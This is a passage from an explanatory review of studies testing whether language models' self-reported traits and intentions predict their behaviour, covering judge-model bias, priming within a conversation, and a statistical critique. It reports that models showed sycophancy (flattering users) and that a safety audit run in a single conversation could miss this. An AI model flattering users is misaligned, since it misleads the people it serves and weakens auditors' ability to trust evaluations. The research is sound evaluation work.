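People and judge models agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were only weakly related to that behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was the only scale on which self-reports and human ratings clearly tended to agree, though the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a reply (0.12). It was a somewhat better predictor of offers of further help (0.35), which are closer to what the items cover.

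These results make human vocabulary an unlikely explanation for the gap, but they do not quite rule out a mismatch between the questionnaire's dimensions and those of behaviour. Contreras took the items from known behaviour but grouped them by how models answered them. The five scales are therefore dimensions of self-description, and behaviour may vary along others. Responsiveness, which combines items from 11 of the 12 original tendencies, could simply measure how much a model presents itself as a good assistant. *Your LLM, Your Style* instead looks for dimensions in models' choices across many situations, without a questionnaire.

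Changing the format may also have contributed to the gap. Of the original 300 items, 60 described a situation and offered four responses. These and the ordinary rating items covered the same 12 tendencies, but they produced unrelated rankings of the models, with a mean correlation of −0.07. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, such scores are unlikely to predict behaviour well, because they do not carry over even from one kind of question to another.

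### When the judge is also a model

Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of replies from the same models. Researchers who used only judge models would have concluded that this scale predicts behaviour. The correlation between self-reports and the judge models' ratings rose to 0.67 after adjustment for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

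The judges and the models under test may have learned similar ideas of what a good assistant is like. A judge's ratings of a reply could then match the model's questionnaire answers even if ordinary users would see different qualities in the reply. Agreement among three judges would not rule this out, because all three could have learned the same ideas.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Contreras did not correct for the fact that such a difference could have appeared on any of five scales. The figures are also statistically compatible with one common factor behind all three sets of scores. It is still sound advice to check a judge model's ratings against people's before using them as a standard. The risk of relying on unchecked ratings is greatest for broad qualities such as helpfulness, and smaller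 when a judge only has to identify which of two options a reply recommends, as in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues.

### The case for specific questions

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a later paper that shares several authors with *The Personality Illusion*, argues that such studies set self-reports too hard a test. Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. A stated intention to do a particular thing predicts much better, with an average correlation of about 0.47. Earlier studies also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so a model had no record of its answers when it acted.

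The researchers replaced the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. According to this theory, a person's intention to act depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they perceive and how much control they think they have. The questions name the act and its setting. A model rates a statement such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", instead of rating itself as "someone who is cautious".

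They tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task as before. The prompts didn't tell the models to act consistently with their answers. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between self-report and behaviour was 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about the level found in people. The best Big Five correlations on those tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 Big Five correlations, three were significant and only one of those had the predicted sign, which is no better than chance.

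A correlation within one conversation has two different explanations. A stable feature of the model, perhaps a result of training, could shape both its answers and its behaviour, which the researchers call common-cause coupling. Or the model could act as it does because the questions and its answers are still in the context, which they call context priming.

Moving the task to a new conversation separates the two explanations, because an earlier answer would no longer affect the model's behaviour, while a common cause still would. The last column of the table shows how strongly each behaviour correlated between the two arrangements.

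| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the two were tested in separate conversations. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in both arrangements (0.59), but their behaviour was not, which suggests that the questions primed the behaviour. A safety audit that asked a model about flattery and then tested it in the same conversation could therefore pass a model that flatters users when it hasn't been asked about flattery first. Only two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations.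 For Qwen3 235B, it fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

For honesty and implicit bias, the researchers see evidence of a common cause. They interpret the negative correlation for bias as a pattern also found in people, who can show more of a bias when they try to suppress it.

The way the researchers calculated the correlations allows a simpler explanation. For each task, some runs asked about one policy and others about a contrasting one, such as sorting words without bias or sorting them by intuition. The researchers then corrected the sign of the behaviour score to match the policy. Suppose a high corrected score always means that the model followed the policy it was asked about, and that a model shows the same bias of 0.5 in every run. Its corrected score is −0.5 in the runs about unbiased sorting and +0.5 in the runs about intuition. If it rates its intention at 5 for the first policy and 2 for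 the second, intention and behaviour correlate at −1. The corrected scores also repeat perfectly in a new conversation, although the model behaved the same way in every run.

This would explain values as extreme as Claude Haiku 4.5's −0.97. Such a value would still show a conflict between what the model endorses and what it does, but not that stronger intentions go with more bias. The same arithmetic could affect the honesty result, which the researchers call provisional because its two policies are not true opposites.

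The comparison with the Big Five is also uneven. Switching between policies creates large differences in stated intentions from run to run, and in a shared conversation it can change behaviour too. Big Five items have no contrasting versions, so their scores could vary only with the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and were much less likely to correlate with anything.

When models were given personas from 30 character descriptions, their self-reports became more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But no model that had lost its overall correlation between self-reports and behavior regained it, and the average correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

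The study's argument for specific questions is still persuasive as advice on test design. A company worried about risky financial advice should ask about risky financial advice, and test the behaviour in a new conversation. The researchers also report that differences between models in self-report correlated with differences in behaviour, and suggest that self-reports could help in choosing a model. But they tested only eleven models, and the larger comparisons by Contreras and by Taubenfeld and colleagues are evidence against this suggestion. The items in those comparisons were narrower than Big Five traits, though none named the exact task.

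### What a low correlation can mean

Unreliable measurement is the easiest explanation for low correlations to check, because it limits how high any correlation can be. Contreras estimated that the reliability of the human ratings was between 0.31 and 0.62. Correcting for this raised the correlation for verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71 but left those for the other four scales between −0.18 and 0.26. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings and one of the two lowest correlations, so unreliable ratings cannot be the main reason its correlation was low.

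A low correlation may also mean that the researcher chose the wrong behaviour. This can easily happen, as it did with the word counts in the reference letters, and we can learn little about the sexism questionnaire from a low correlation with those counts. The reply probabilities that Choi and colleagues used have a similar weakness, since they partly depend on length. Researchers can guard against this problem by measuring the behaviour in two independent ways and checking whether the two agree, as people and judge models did in Contreras's study.

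The weak link between broad traits and single acts in people is a good defence for a study with one narrow task, but it loses force when researchers average over many acts. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.20 with each of 20 acts, and the acts correlate at 0.10 with one another. The trait's correlation with their average is

0.20 × √20 / √(1 + 19 × 0.10) = 0.53

Averaging across situations cancels much of what is peculiar to each one. Taubenfeld and colleagues had hundreds of scenarios per trait before they removed those on which people agreed. If self-reports were even modestly related to each piece of advice, the relationship should have been visible in the averages.

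A low correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour is weak evidence that models have no dispositions. In Contreras's study, people and judge models could agree about guardedness only because some models behaved more cautiously than others. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that a model's 20 replies to the same scenario usually recommended the same option, with average agreement above 90 per cent even where people were evenly split. These models have definite tendencies, but their questionnaire answers predict them poorly.

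Sycophancy is harder to classify because the behaviour was not consistent across the two arrangements, but one of them included the questionnaire, which may have changed the behaviour. Running the task in two separate conversations without the questionnaire would show whether models have a stable tendency that a self-report could predict.
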